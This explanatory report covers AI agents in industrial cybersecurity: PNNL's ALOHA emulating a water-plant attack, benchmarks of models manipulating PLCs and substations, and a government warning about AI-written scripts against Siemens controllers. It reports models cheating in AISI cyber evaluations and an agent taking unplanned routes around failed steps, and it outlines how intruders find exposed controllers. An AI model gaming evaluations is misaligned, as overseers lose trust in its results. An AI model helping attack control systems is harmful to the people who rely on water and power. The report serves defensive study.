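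At Monterrey the model took only hours to find the gateway, which leaves little time to act on an alert. If a utility's staff check alerts each morning, an intruder who gets in at six in the evening has all night to reach the login page and try the list. Small utilities can rarely afford staff to monitor alerts overnight, but they can set a gateway to lock an account after repeated failed logins, or arrange in advance for whoever is on duty to disconnect the office network from the plant.

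## A national laboratory's simulated attacks on a water treatment plant

Staff at a water utility can use adversary emulation to find out how their defences would have coped with the Monterrey intrusion. Adversary emulation means replaying a known attack on a replica of the system to see which defences fail. Staff can then change the defences and replay the attack to check whether the changes work.

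Emulating an attack has been slow and expensive because someone has to rebuild the attack first. In January 2026 the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), part of the US Department of Energy, announced that its AI agent, ALOHA, had taken about three hours to rebuild an attack of more than 100 steps on a model water treatment plant. PNNL estimates that this would normally take weeks. The laboratory built ALOHA on Anthropic's Claude.

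### From a written report to a working attack

Defenders usually learn about an attack from a text document. Loc Truong, the data scientist who leads the project, says in PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) that someone then has to re-implement the entire attack. The document might record that the intruder gained administrator rights but omit the settings that made this possible and the steps the intruder had to take first.

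Some of the work is already automated. The non-profit MITRE publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour, and Caldera, free software for emulating it. A person gives Caldera a list of steps, and a small program on each test machine carries them out and reports the results. But people still have to enter many settings by hand and fix the new errors that repeat runs produce. According to *Bounty Hunter* (2025), most earlier tools also set the whole sequence before the run begins, so they can't adapt to what they find. If the fourth step fails to create a file that the fifth step needs, the rest of the attack may fail too.

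ALOHA adds a language model to this process. Axios' *National labs are quietly making breakthroughs in AI-powered cyber defense* describes how the parts fit together:

1. An analyst describes a real or hypothetical attack in ordinary English.
2. Claude expands the description into a sequence of steps that a computer can carry out. Its scaffold includes ready-made tools for common actions on a network.
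3. Caldera runs the steps on an isolated test network.
4. ALOHA checks whether each step had the intended effect and changes the next action if it didn't.
5. The analyst changes the conditions, for example by adding a security product, and replays the attack.

People did a lot of the work behind what Truong calls "click and go". They built the scaffold and its tools, prepared the test network, and chose the attack. They also have to judge whether the result resembles the original attack and decide which defences to change.

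### Recovering from errors

One of the ready-made tools, which was unreliable, bypasses User Account Control, a Windows feature that limits what programs can do without an administrator's approval. According to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, when the tool failed during one run, Claude switched to another known technique and reached the same goal.

Truong gives a similar example, possibly from the same run, in SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection*. A lost network connection prevented ALOHA from downloading a file that the researchers had prepared. ALOHA went back to the written description and found a way to reach the objective without the file, which the researchers had not planned.

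These recoveries save people a lot of repair work, but they make the emulation less exact. If an owner is testing whether a new rule blocks a certain technique and the agent replaces the blocked technique with another, the attack still succeeds. The owner may then wrongly conclude that the rule did nothing, so the owner has to check the record of each step. ALOHA records the tools and commands it uses, according to IT Brew's *ALOHA tool uses GenAI to emulate adversaries* (2026).

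An agent can also correct mistakes that are useful to defenders. PNNL cybersecurity researcher Kristopher Willis mentions a leaked manual from the criminals behind the Conti ransomware. Its English translation contains wrong commands, which defenders can use to recognise the group. If the agent corrects them, the rebuilt attack may work better than the original but lack those identifying signs.

### How the laboratory reached its estimate

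PNNL has not published a method for its estimate of "weeks", and neither it nor Anthropic reports that anyone rebuilt the same attack by hand for comparison. The estimate seems to rest on the researchers' experience. In the SIGNAL Media interview, Willis discusses a different attack, based on the Conti manual. Willis recalls that a person took about 20 to 30 days to work through the manual's 30 or 40 pages, build the techniques and make sure they worked, and says that ALOHA does it "in a matter of an hour".

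The conclusion would hold even if the estimate of manual time were much too high. Three 40-hour working weeks are 120 hours, 40 times as long as ALOHA took. If the manual work really took only a quarter of that time, ALOHA would still be ten times faster.

Faster execution explains little of the difference in time. Truong says a small action might take ALOHA a millisecond and a person several minutes, but at five minutes each, a person could carry out 100 steps in just over eight hours. People must therefore spend most of the weeks working out the steps and correcting the ones that fail, work that the language model takes over.

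PNNL says that "defending against" the attack took three hours, while Anthropic says that reconstructing it took that long. Anthropic's version is more plausible, since PNNL gives no details of any repairs made in that time. The figure appears to exclude the time spent building ALOHA and the replica, though researchers can reuse both for other attacks.

### How complete are the rebuilt attacks?

A quick reconstruction is of limited use if it omits much of the original attack. PNNL has not published how many of ALOHA's steps worked or how closely they matched the original, but another team has measured a similar system. In *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) combined Caldera with several language models. They used 11 detailed reports from South Korea's internet security agency on real intrusions and rebuilt each attack five times. The table gives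 the averages for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which produced the most faithful reconstructions.

| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Steps in the rebuilt attack | 27 |
| Steps that worked at the first attempt | 70% |
| Steps that worked after up to three rounds of repair | 84% |
| Techniques in the report that the rebuilt attack included | 52% |
| Techniques in the rebuilt attack that the report contained | 74% |
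| Time to write and repair the steps | 3.3 minutes |
| Cost of tokens | $0.35 |

The rebuilt attacks achieved the original attackers' final goal for all 11 reports, even though they included only about half of the techniques. One report listed 54 techniques, and the rebuilt attack included 19 of them. Some of the missing ones had merged into other steps, so the count somewhat understates what the system reproduced. Even so, an owner who replayed this attack would learn little about defences against the techniques that were actually absent, and might wrongly conclude that the test was complete because the attack reached its goal.

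The system did worse with ten reports from another collection, where reports are typically much shorter. Only 33% of the steps worked at first, and 65% worked after repair. A utility with a brief, vague account of an attack would probably get a less reliable reconstruction.

Choi and colleagues used a small network of Windows office computers and switched off security software such as Windows Defender. Their figures show how often the attack steps run without that software, and would probably be lower on a defended network. They didn't test industrial equipment, so the figures are only a rough guide to ALOHA's performance on the water plant.

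### What the defenders learned

PNNL says its researchers used ALOHA to strengthen the model plant's defences. It describes a routine in which ALOHA attacks, the target responds, defenders improve the protection and ALOHA attacks again. But neither PNNL nor Anthropic says which defences failed, what the defenders changed or whether the changes stopped the attack. Their main published lesson is that blocking one technique may not be enough, because Claude quickly found another when its tool failed.

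Suppose a replayed attack has 100 steps. The intruder copies the plant's configuration files at step 40, but the first alert comes at step 70. The owner adds a rule meant to detect step 20 and replays the attack. An alert at step 20 would give staff a chance to act before they lose the files. The owner still needs to test the rule during normal work, because staff will soon ignore a rule that raises 50 false alarms a day. The latest version of ALOHA suggests defences, and Truong says that an owner's security tools can generate detection rules from the replayed attack.

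Anthropic fairly calls the experiment a proof of concept. It shows that a model with expert guidance can quickly rebuild a known attack on a replica, but not that the model can discover a new attack or break into a working plant. The only technique Anthropic describes concerns Windows, and neither organisation says whether the attack reached the controllers or disturbed the water treatment. The experiment therefore leaves open the question from Monterrey of how much a model could do inside a control system.

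The tests took place in summer 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had replaced with stronger models by the time it published the results. A current model would probably need less help. Other researchers have tested how often agents succeed against industrial equipment on their own.

### Why testing a working plant is dangerous

An owner could get the most realistic results by replaying an attack on the plant itself, but even a simple survey can cause an accident there. Duggan (2005), in *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems*, a report from the American research centre Sandia National Laboratories, describes three cases:

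- Testers sent a routine message to every address on a network to see which machines would answer. A nine-foot robotic arm on standby swung through 180 degrees. The person in the room was out of its reach.
- A similar survey, meant only to make an inventory, froze a system in a chip factory and destroyed $50,000 worth of silicon wafers.
- Consultants testing a gas utility's office network strayed into a part connected to the control system. The control system locked up, and the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

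Duggan explains that industrial computers often have old processors and slow networks, which the traffic from a test can overwhelm. Their software may also contain errors that never appear in normal use, when the machines receive only the few kinds of message they expect. Equipment has improved since 2005, but plants use the same machines for decades. Testing can destroy equipment even away from a plant, as happened in research on a WAGO controller described in a later section.

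ALOHA's way of recovering from errors would increase this danger in a working plant. When an action fails, it tries another way. This usually does little harm on an office computer, but each new attempt could freeze an old controller, and an agent can make many attempts before an operator notices. An agent may also take a step nobody planned, as ALOHA did when it couldn't download the prepared file.

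Duggan recommends finding machines by reading the configuration of network equipment, tracing cables or listening to existing traffic. A language model could help read the configurations without sending anything to the plant. For tests that must send traffic, Duggan advises using a duplicate of the system. Anyone who tests a working system should tell its operators and, where manual control is possible, have people present who can run the plant by hand.

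### How far a replica can replace the plant

The model water plant belongs to a programme run by the US cyber security agency CISA. CISA's *Control Environment Laboratory Resource* lists ten replicas, including electrical substations, a chemical plant and a seaport. Two national laboratories host the replicas, which government staff and infrastructure owners use for training and research. In a typical exercise, one team of people attacks while another defends.

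The water plant is a small-scale replica with real pumps, valves, tanks, sensors and controllers. PNNL says the replica can reproduce faults such as an overflowing tank, badly mixed or filtered water, and operators losing track of what the plant is doing. According to PNNL's *Control Environment Laboratory Resource*, the laboratory also connects its replicas to models of office networks and has checked the replicas' accuracy with industry. Defenders can therefore follow an attack from an office computer to a pump without risking anyone's water supply.

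CISA calls its replicas "benchtop models", and some parts only imitate the real process. Air replaces ozone, and small lights represent the ultraviolet lamps that disinfect the water. The replica can show that an intruder has switched off disinfection, but not how unsafe the water would become. Timing may also differ, since a small tank can overflow much sooner than a city reservoir, so the operators of a real plant might have longer to react.

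A bigger limitation is that the replica represents a typical plant, while the United States has over 153,000 public drinking water systems. AISI could copy its research platform exactly because the platform is software, but a water utility can't copy its pumps and wiring that way. Even a replica based on the utility's own diagrams would lack any connection missing from them, such as a forgotten radio link, which an intruder might use to get in.

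The lessons about office networks probably transfer best. Tina Ellis, a security analyst who protects the laboratory itself, took part in two exercises based on water treatment plants. She expects intruders to use many of the same techniques against the laboratory, such as the way they first get in (PNNL, 2024). Lessons about controllers depend more on the exact model and firmware. A utility could test a spare controller of the same type on a bench, which costs far less than building a replica of the whole plant but won't show how the controller affects the rest of it.

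Truong thinks ALOHA could help small organisations most, and Willis hopes a single IT worker could use it. That person would still need somewhere safe to run the attack and enough knowledge to interpret the results. Cheaper reconstruction might also encourage organisations to share rebuilt attacks, which they have little reason to do after spending tens of thousands of dollars on one. But a shared attack or a public version of ALOHA could also help intruders. Truong would like to release the program as open source, but Willis says it would first have to go through an approval process.

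The team also wants to use ALOHA to check software patches. It would turn evidence of a vulnerability into a working attack, run the attack against the patched program and look for ways around the patch. This could catch patches that pass ordinary tests but leave the underlying flaw in place. It would be harder than rebuilding the attack on the water plant, because ALOHA would have to find a way around the patch without a report describing one.

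## Tests of AI agents on industrial control equipment

In 2026, researchers tested in several ways what AI models can do with industrial equipment they can already reach. The Monterrey and PNNL cases don't show this, because the Monterrey attacker never got past a login page and PNNL has not said whether its rebuilt attack reached the controllers. Success rates in the tests ranged from about 5% to nearly 100%. Much of the difference comes from the tasks, since reading a description of a circuit breaker is much easier than keeping a plant in a dangerous state.

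*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tests models on 81 tasks involving the computers that protect electrical substations. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can disrupt simulated plants connected to real controllers. AISI built Cooling Tower, a simulated network with office and industrial parts. The security company Frenos had models write attack plans (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*).

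| Test | What the model received | What counted as success | What the test left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CritBench (April) | Configuration files, recorded network traffic or access to a simulated device | A correct answer or a changed value in the device | Real hardware and any physical process |
| Cooling Tower (May) | A foothold in the network | Completing the whole attack | Active defenders and any penalty for setting off alerts |
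| PLCBench (August) | A controller's address, a description of the process and a harmful goal | Keeping the simulated process in the harmful state for 30 seconds | The break-in, human operators and damage to equipment |
| Frenos (October) | Information about possible targets | A complete attack plan | Carrying out the plan |

### What a substation's configuration file reveals

A substation connects power lines, often at different voltages, and contains circuit breakers that cut off a line when something goes wrong. In a digital substation, small computers called protection relays measure the current and control when the breakers open. An international standard, IEC 61850, defines how these devices are described and how they exchange data. Engineers record the setup in a configuration file, a long text document in which every item has a label.

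The file lists the substation's voltage levels, the equipment on each line and the relay that protects the line. It also gives network addresses, the makers of the devices and how the network is divided. It may show that one relay is connected to two parts of the network that are supposed to be separate. In the graph model, that relay could add an edge that is missing from the network diagram. The owner can use the file to find the relay before an intruder does, or compare two versions to find equipment that someone added without recording it.

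With the researchers' specialised tools, four of the five models in CritBench correctly answered between 94.7% and 97.4% of the questions about these files. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, did equally well without the tools.

The standard makes this easy because it gives each protective function a fixed label, whichever company made the relay. One task was to count a relay's time-overcurrent functions, which open a breaker if the current stays too high for too long. A model that knows the label can search the file for it and count the matches. The file contains the answer and doesn't change while the model works, and a mistake along the way has no consequences. A human engineer could do the same, but would take longer. GPT-5.1 needed 25 seconds and three cents for a typical CritBench task.

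### Why live devices were harder

Thirty of the CritBench tasks used configuration files, 30 used recorded network traffic, and 21 required the model to work with a running device. The table shows each model's success rate without and with the specialised tools.

| Model | Files | Recorded traffic | Live device | All 81 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.7% → 94.7% | 85.0% → 93.3% | 60.1% → 98.1% | 82.5% → 95.1% |
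| Qwen3.5 | 80.5% → 96.9% | 90.0% → 86.7% | 25.5% → 82.4% | 69.8% → 89.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 86.4% → 97.4% | 75.0% → 86.7% | 31.2% → 82.6% | 67.9% → 89.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.3% → 96.1% | 76.7% → 83.3% | 48.3% → 76.6% | 69.9% → 86.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | 46.7% → 79.1% | 23.3% → 33.3% | 39.9% → 57.2% | 36.3% → 56.5% |

On a live device, the agent has to connect, find the right value and send a correctly formed request, and an error at any point can make the attempt fail. An industrial device may respond to a faulty request with only a number or nothing at all, whereas a web server usually returns an explanation of what was wrong. Keppler and colleagues report that the agents often tried to change read-only values. The agents also misunderstood numerical codes, and some repeated the same failing step.

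The specialised tools wrap industrial messages in ready-made functions that return readable results. They raised the five models' average success rate by 38 percentage points on the live device, 15 on files and 7 on recorded traffic. The models evidently already knew a good deal about substations and mainly lacked a reliable way to communicate with the equipment.

Keppler and colleagues rightly conclude that models struggle to manipulate live systems without such tools, but GPT-5.1 completed 98.1% of the live tasks with them. An intruder may not have to build the tools by hand, since Claude wrote the attack tools used at Monterrey.

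The live tasks still differed greatly from an attack on a substation. The researchers gave the agent the device's address and permission to read and change its values. The device was a program that ran real industrial protocols, and its "breaker" was a value in memory. A physical relay runs the manufacturer's firmware, which may behave differently. Opening one breaker also may not cut off anyone's electricity if the grid can deliver it by another route.

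### Two sets of overall scores

The text of the CritBench paper gives GPT-5.1 an overall score of 86.4%, which appears nowhere in its table of results. The table's combined figures are averages weighted by the number of tasks. For GPT-5.1 without the tools, the calculation is

(30 × 95.7 + 30 × 85.0 + 21 × 60.1) / 81 = 82.5.

The same calculation with the tools gives 95.1. The overall score lies between the two, so it probably mixes both kinds of run. Keppler and colleagues don't explain the mix, but two runs without the tools for every run with them would give

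(2 × 82.5 + 95.1) / 3 = 86.7.

This mix also gives 76.3% for Qwen3.5 and 43.0% for GPT-5 nano, compared with 76.6% and 43.3% in the text. All three estimates are within 0.3 points of the published scores, so I think this is roughly what happened. In the text, the tools raised success from 58.1% to 77.8% across all runs, while a simple average of the five models in the table rises from 65.3% to 83.4%. The gains are similar, at about 20 and 18 points.

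For most purposes, the table's figures are better than a mixed score, which depends on how often the researchers happened to run each setup. A mixed score also hides how much the tools helped, which is the most useful finding.

### Real controllers and simulated plants

Zhou and colleagues tested five AI models on four commercial PLCs, made by Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi. A computer simulated the plant, sent sensor readings to the PLC and applied the PLC's commands to the simulation. The PLCs ran as they would in a real plant, but without the risk of a physical overflow or overheating. The four simulated processes were a water tank, a heating process, a heated tank in which both level and temperature matter, and a set of four linked tanks. Each model attempted all 16 combinations of PLC and process three times, for a total of 240 attempts.

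The agent received the controller's address, a description of the process, a harmful goal and limited readings from the plant. It also had publicly available software for industrial protocols. The researchers did not tell it which protocol the controller used, where the controller stored each value or what the control program did. Each attempt was limited to one hour and 100 actions, and lasted about half an hour on average.

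Before the tests, the researchers ran each process for an hour without interference to check that it did not go wrong by itself. They also used their own script to confirm that every goal was reachable. Scores came from independent records of the network, controller and process, so an agent could not earn credit by falsely reporting success.

| Stage | Attempts that reached it | Stopped just before it |
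|---|---|---|
| Start | 240 | – |
| Found the controller's service | 191 | 49 |
| Read valid data from it | 142 | 49 |
| Changed any value | 141 | 1 |
| Changed a value relevant to the process | 137 | 4 |
| Disturbed the process for 5 seconds | 115 | 22 |
| Held the harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 | 40 |

In total, 98 attempts stopped before a valid reading, five stopped between the reading and a relevant change, and 62 changed a relevant value without achieving the goal. The other 75, or 31.3%, succeeded. That rate is the product of three others:

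142/240 × 137/142 × 75/137 = 59% × 96% × 55% ≈ 31%.

The 96% should worry owners most, because once an agent could read from a controller, hardly anything prevented it from changing the process. The researchers had deliberately left the controllers open to changes, so the figure describes plants where anyone who can read a value can also alter it, not plants in general.

### Why an accepted command is not yet harm

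About 45% of the attempts that changed a relevant value failed to achieve the goal, although the controller had accepted the change. A PLC works in a continuous cycle of reading the sensors, running its program, and sending commands to the pumps and valves. If an intruder changes a value that the program calculates, the program may overwrite it in the next cycle.

Suppose a controller keeps a 10,000-litre tank half full and recalculates its pump command ten times a second. An intruder switches on the pump, which delivers 20 litres a second. The controller accepts the command, but its program switches the pump off a tenth of a second later, after the pump has added two litres. Filling the tank to 85% would take another 3,500 litres, or almost three minutes of continuous pumping. The intruder's software would report that the command had succeeded, but an operator looking at the tank would see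 no change.

Even a lasting change may have little effect. Another part of the program may open a drain when the level gets too high, or the changed value may matter only during startup. An intruder who pushes the process too far may trigger a protective shutdown, which costs the owner money but prevents a worse outcome. The results for the four simulated processes show that the effect of a change depends heavily on the physics of the process.

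| Process | Goal, to be held for 30 seconds | Attempts with a relevant change | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | Level above 85% | 34 | 25 (74%) |
| Heating | Temperature above 130°C | 36 | 20 (56%) |
| Heated tank | Level above 85% and temperature above 60°C | 34 | 19 (56%) |
| Four linked tanks | One tank above 85%, another between 45% and 60% | 33 | 11 (33%) |

In the linked tanks, a change to one tank affects the others, so an agent has to raise one level without disrupting another. In the heating process, the controller forces cooling above 135°C, only five degrees above the temperature where the goal begins. In most failed attempts on the heating process and the heated tank, the agent disturbed the plant for five seconds but couldn't hold the required state for 30 seconds.

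Failed attempts can still do harm. Including the successes, 115 of the 240 attempts (48%) disturbed the process for at least five seconds. Real equipment may also react badly to the traffic itself, as in Duggan's report, where control systems froze.

An agent can also succeed in PLCBench without causing damage. Keeping a tank 85% full for 30 seconds, for example, spills nothing. The researchers chose goals that their own protective programs did not fully cover, and checked in advance that each was reachable. A plant with a separate safety system might make such states impossible, whatever the intruder did to the main controller. The successes show that an agent can push a simple process into a chosen state while the controller is still running. Zhou and colleagues compare this to the step that made Stuxnet so serious. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian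 nuclear plant. Its makers needed detailed knowledge of the target in advance, whereas the agents in PLCBench worked out part of what they needed during the attempt.

### One model did much better than the rest

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 38 of the 75 successes, from 48 attempts of its own. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had 15, Kimi K2.7 had nine, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had eight and DeepSeek V4 Pro had five. Refusals counted as failures, so a low score could partly reflect a developer's safeguards.

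The overall success rate after a relevant change was 55%, but it varied widely by model. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of the 40 attempts in which it made such a change (95%), while the other four models together succeeded in 37 of 97 (38%). The physical process was hardly an obstacle for GPT-5.5 once it had found the right value to change, but it was a serious one for most of the other models. GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once in all 16 combinations of controller and process, though it succeeded in all three attempts for only nine of them.

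Most of its failures came earlier, in communicating with the controllers. On two of the controllers, agents of all kinds obtained valid data in 118 of 120 attempts. On the other two, they did so in only 24 of 120, and the three models with the fewest successes failed in all 72 of their attempts. When the researchers ran the same processes on a software controller with one common protocol, all 60 attempts changed a relevant value and 30 achieved the goal. That success rate is close to the rate on real controllers after an agent had changed a relevant value, which suggests that an unfamiliar protocol makes it harder for agents to communicate with a controller but doesn't hinder them much after that.

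GPT-5.5 obtained data from the two difficult controllers in 16 of 24 attempts, using public software and no inside information, so an obscure protocol is not reliable protection. OpenAI has since released stronger models, and CritBench shows that suitable tools can quickly remove the difficulty of working with such a protocol.

Giving the agents more detailed readings from the plant also helped them. In a separate comparison, the success rate after a relevant change rose from 44% (38 of 86 attempts) to 64% (57 of 89) with these readings. A supplier who only needs to watch a plant's performance should therefore not have permission to change its settings. Zhou and colleagues also recommend that owners limit which computers can connect to a controller and reject changes that make no sense in the plant's current state. They did not test how well these defences work.

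### Cooling Tower: crossing a whole network

In CritBench's live tasks and in PLCBench, the agent starts out connected to the equipment. In AISI's Cooling Tower, the agent has to reach the equipment through a simulated network. It starts with access to that network, so the test leaves out the initial break-in, but it includes the office computers an intruder would have to get through to reach a plant.

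In the first serious attempt at the Cooling Tower range, Claude Mythos Preview failed to finish because it got stuck in the office sections, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. The failure therefore revealed little about the model's ability to attack industrial systems. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had become the first to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

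Ten attempts give only a rough estimate. With three successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But even a 30% success rate would be enough for a patient intruder on an undefended network. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.3, the chance of at least one success in five is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

The cost would deter few people. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a full-length run on its ranges at about $85 with two earlier Claude models, and less with open-weight models, which are some months behind the leading models.

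Failed attempts are riskier for an attacker on a defended network, because each one may alert someone. Cooling Tower had no active defenders, so an agent lost nothing by setting off alerts. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes how testers from CISA broke into a water facility and a government organisation. The water facility quickly detected and isolated the intrusion, whereas the government organisation failed to act on its security alerts. Two organisations are a tiny sample, but they show how much the defenders' response can matter after a break-in.

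Models may also have cheated to get scores like these. In July, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a completed range is good evidence only if someone has checked how the model completed it.

Since May, two OpenAI models have taken over Zero Energy, the hardened company network in AISI's tests. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards switched off, solved it in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The office computers held up Mythos Preview in April, so the new models would probably do better on Cooling Tower too. Zero Energy can't confirm this because it doesn't test what a model does after reaching the industrial equipment.

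### Frenos: attack plans on paper

Frenos gave ten models information about possible industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to a given objective. The study included nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 required a complete plan.

| Models | Complete plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Three best | About 90% |
| Three that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
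| Best American open-weight model | 5.2% |

Oddly, models that Frenos placed at the frontier did far worse than the three best, and worse than an open-weight model. The weaker models may have refused many of the requests, or the simple scaffold may have suited some models better than others. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't repeat the tests to find out why, and owners can't use the study to judge how dangerous a particular model is.

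A plan is also easier to produce than an attack. A planner can write a plan that may look complete just by stating that an intruder will change the pump's setting. In PLCBench, the agent had to find the setting, communicate with the controller and deal with the program's response. A model with a 90% planning score could fail at any of these steps.

On the other hand, a planner can't learn from failures as the PLCBench agents could. Sabin reports that Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, thinks a better scaffold could have raised the scores. That seems likely given CritBench's results, although Frenos sells security to industrial companies and benefits if they are worried. The study is best read as evidence that some models can combine facts about an industrial network into a plausible attack path, which fits what Claude did at Monterrey.

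### Established and unproven abilities

Several models, including open-weight ones, read industrial configuration files well in CritBench, where the researchers knew the correct answers. Owners should assume that anyone who steals such a file can use a model to understand it within minutes.

There is also strong evidence that the better agents can change values in equipment that they can reach and that accepts their requests. CritBench shows this for a simulated device and PLCBench for four real controllers. Neither study tested whether agents can do so when the controller requires a password or accepts commands only from approved computers.

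Whether an AI agent could cause a lasting physical effect in a real plant is less certain. GPT-5.5 often did so in tests, but these used simple simulated processes, with one controller at a time and no operator to intervene. In a real plant, an operator might notice a tank's rising level, switch to manual control and close a valve. A plant with hundreds of connected controllers could be harder to manipulate, or it could have weak points that a single tank lacks.

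One study used physical equipment rather than simulated plants. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that models in an isolated laboratory at the consulting company Booz Allen met every objective in eight scenarios and moved the equipment. They got from a compromised machine at the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. Booz Allen sells security services and ran the tests itself, and the perfect score suggests that the scenarios were too easy to show the models' limits. The result is still some evidence that agents can succeed on physical equipment as well as in software.

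None of these tests shows that an agent can get past alert defenders, take control of a working plant and damage it. An agent that can move a machine in a laboratory may not be able to break one. The time between an accepted command and its physical effect will remain the least understood part of the problem until someone tests agents against operators who can respond. In the invented tank, that time was almost three minutes, which is long enough for an operator who is watching to respond but far too short for one who has to drive to the site.

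## The Siemens controller warning and the WAGO experiment

In 2026, five American government agencies and a security company gave very different accounts of how much skill it takes to attack an industrial controller with AI. On 19 August, the agencies warned that intruders were using AI-written scripts against Siemens controllers, and that AI was "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time such attacks require. In September, Forescout, which sells security products for industrial networks, reported that its researchers had used Claude to adapt an attack from one controller model to another. They succeeded, but Claude needed so much help that an expert might have finished sooner without it.

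### What the agencies warned about

The National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* in 2026. It describes intruders who look up American controllers in public databases of internet-connected machines. They use AI to help write scripts that can read and change a controller's memory, and they disguise the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The most targeted sectors are critical manufacturing, energy, water and wastewater, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities.

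The agencies judge that the intruders are "likely" exploring plants and preparing to disrupt them later. They think the intruders are testing their techniques on particular controller models and reading values from controllers to learn how each plant works.

The intruders rely on known weaknesses. Some of the controllers run outdated software with published vulnerabilities, and others still have factory settings that require little or no authentication. The agencies name no particular flaw, and Tenable's *Frequently asked questions about the active threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* concludes that no single patch can remove the threat. Smart Industry's *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs* quotes Siemens as saying that the attackers were exploiting "potential misconfigurations or insecure operations". Siemens has an interest in blaming its customers'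 settings, but an intruder doesn't need a software flaw if the owner has put the controller on the internet and it accepts commands from anyone who connects.

### What the agencies did not publish

The agencies don't explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts. They may have recovered the intruders' conversations with a model, as Gambit did in the Mexican case, or an AI company may have told them, and either would be strong evidence. They may also have inferred it from the code, which is less reliable. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that several of the agencies referred questions to NSA and the White House, which had not answered by publication.

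Dragos' *ZionSiphon* examines the code of the crude malware aimed at Israeli water plants. The malware was supposed to check that it had reached a desalination plant by looking for certain programs and folders, but all the names it looked for were fictional. Dragos thinks a language model guessed them. Evidence of this kind from code is easiest to find when the code is bad, since a script that works may show no trace of its author. The agencies advise owners to look for connections with the regular timing of a script, but a script written by a person would have the same timing.

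The agencies also report no damage. They list accidents, stoppages and ruined equipment as possible consequences, and a summary by the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University describes reconnaissance and testing "rather than confirmed destructive attacks". The intruders changed values in controllers as well as reading them, but the agencies don't make clear whether this happened in working plants or on the intruders' own test equipment. The agencies don't say how many victims there were or who the intruders were, so the words "cybercriminals" and "crack" in Smart Industry's headline go further than the evidence.

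Another series of attacks that summer did cause harm. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) relays a 30 July CISA alert that attackers had reached water utilities' controllers over the internet, changed passwords to lock operators out, and changed network addresses so that the controllers lost contact. Some utilities had to tell customers to boil their water, and staff ran equipment by hand for long periods. Cybersecurity Dive reports that some operators briefly suspended water service or dealt with sewage floods. Authorities suspect hackers linked to Iran, whereas the Siemens warning names no suspects. None of these actions requires AI, so the harm is evidence of the danger of exposed controllers, not of AI-written scripts.

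### Why controllers are on the internet

Suppose a water company has a pumping station an hour's drive from its office. A contractor fits a mobile modem to the controller so that he can adjust the pump from home, and nobody adds the modem to the network diagram. Years later the contractor has moved on, but anyone who finds the modem's address can still connect to the controller. In the graph model, this attack path has one step, and the separation between the company's office and plant networks doesn't block it.

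Many real sites resemble this one. Censys, which scans the internet for connected devices, counted about 134,000 addresses with exposed industrial control services in early 2026, roughly 4% more than in 2024. About 70% were on consumer and mobile networks. The equipment is often in unstaffed substations, pump houses and remote wells, where a mobile connection may be the only one available. CISA warned in July that operators, suppliers and contractors may install mobile modems without recording them, and that routine scans of a company's own addresses then miss them.

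The modems also make it hard to warn the owners. Modat's *Thousands of Siemens PLCs Are Listening. So Are Threat Actors* (2026) counted 7,435 exposed Siemens S7 services in 77 countries on the day after the warning. Of the 362 in the United States, 291 were on the networks of two mobile carriers. Public records for such an address usually show the carrier, not the customer. The carrier has no authority over the controller, and the owner may never hear about the problem.

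These counts are rough. Censys' *CISA Alert* reports that Censys found 4,117 Siemens S7-1200 controllers on 30 July, 86% of them in Greece, Spain, Italy and Austria. That is about 3,500 in those four countries, but three weeks later Modat found only 1,342 Siemens services of any type there. The two companies probably identify controllers by different signs, so each misses some that the other finds. Flare's *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* points out that one site may have several devices, so the number of addresses isn't the number of plants. Modat also suspects that some of the 99 services it found on cloud and hosting networks are decoys set up by researchers.

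Old firmware and hardware make the exposure worse. In Modat's survey, only 44 of about 5,449 S7-1200 devices ran the newest firmware. Modat also found 399 controllers from the older S7-300 series, which lacks the access protection built into newer designs. Six of the exposed controllers were safety controllers, which are meant to stop a process before it injures someone or damages the plant.

### How public information replaces specialist knowledge

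An intruder needs to know what an industrial controller looks like on a network, how to communicate with it and which weaknesses it has. All of this is now public. Search companies record how machines respond when contacted, and a controller's response often includes its exact model and firmware version. Security notices list the known flaws in each version, and manuals explain how the controller stores its data. Free software libraries, which engineers use for legitimate work, handle the communication.

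A language model can read the manual, choose the right functions from the library and write a script. If the script fails, the intruder can paste in the error and ask for a correction. This removes much of the difficulty that agents in PLCBench had communicating with unfamiliar controllers.

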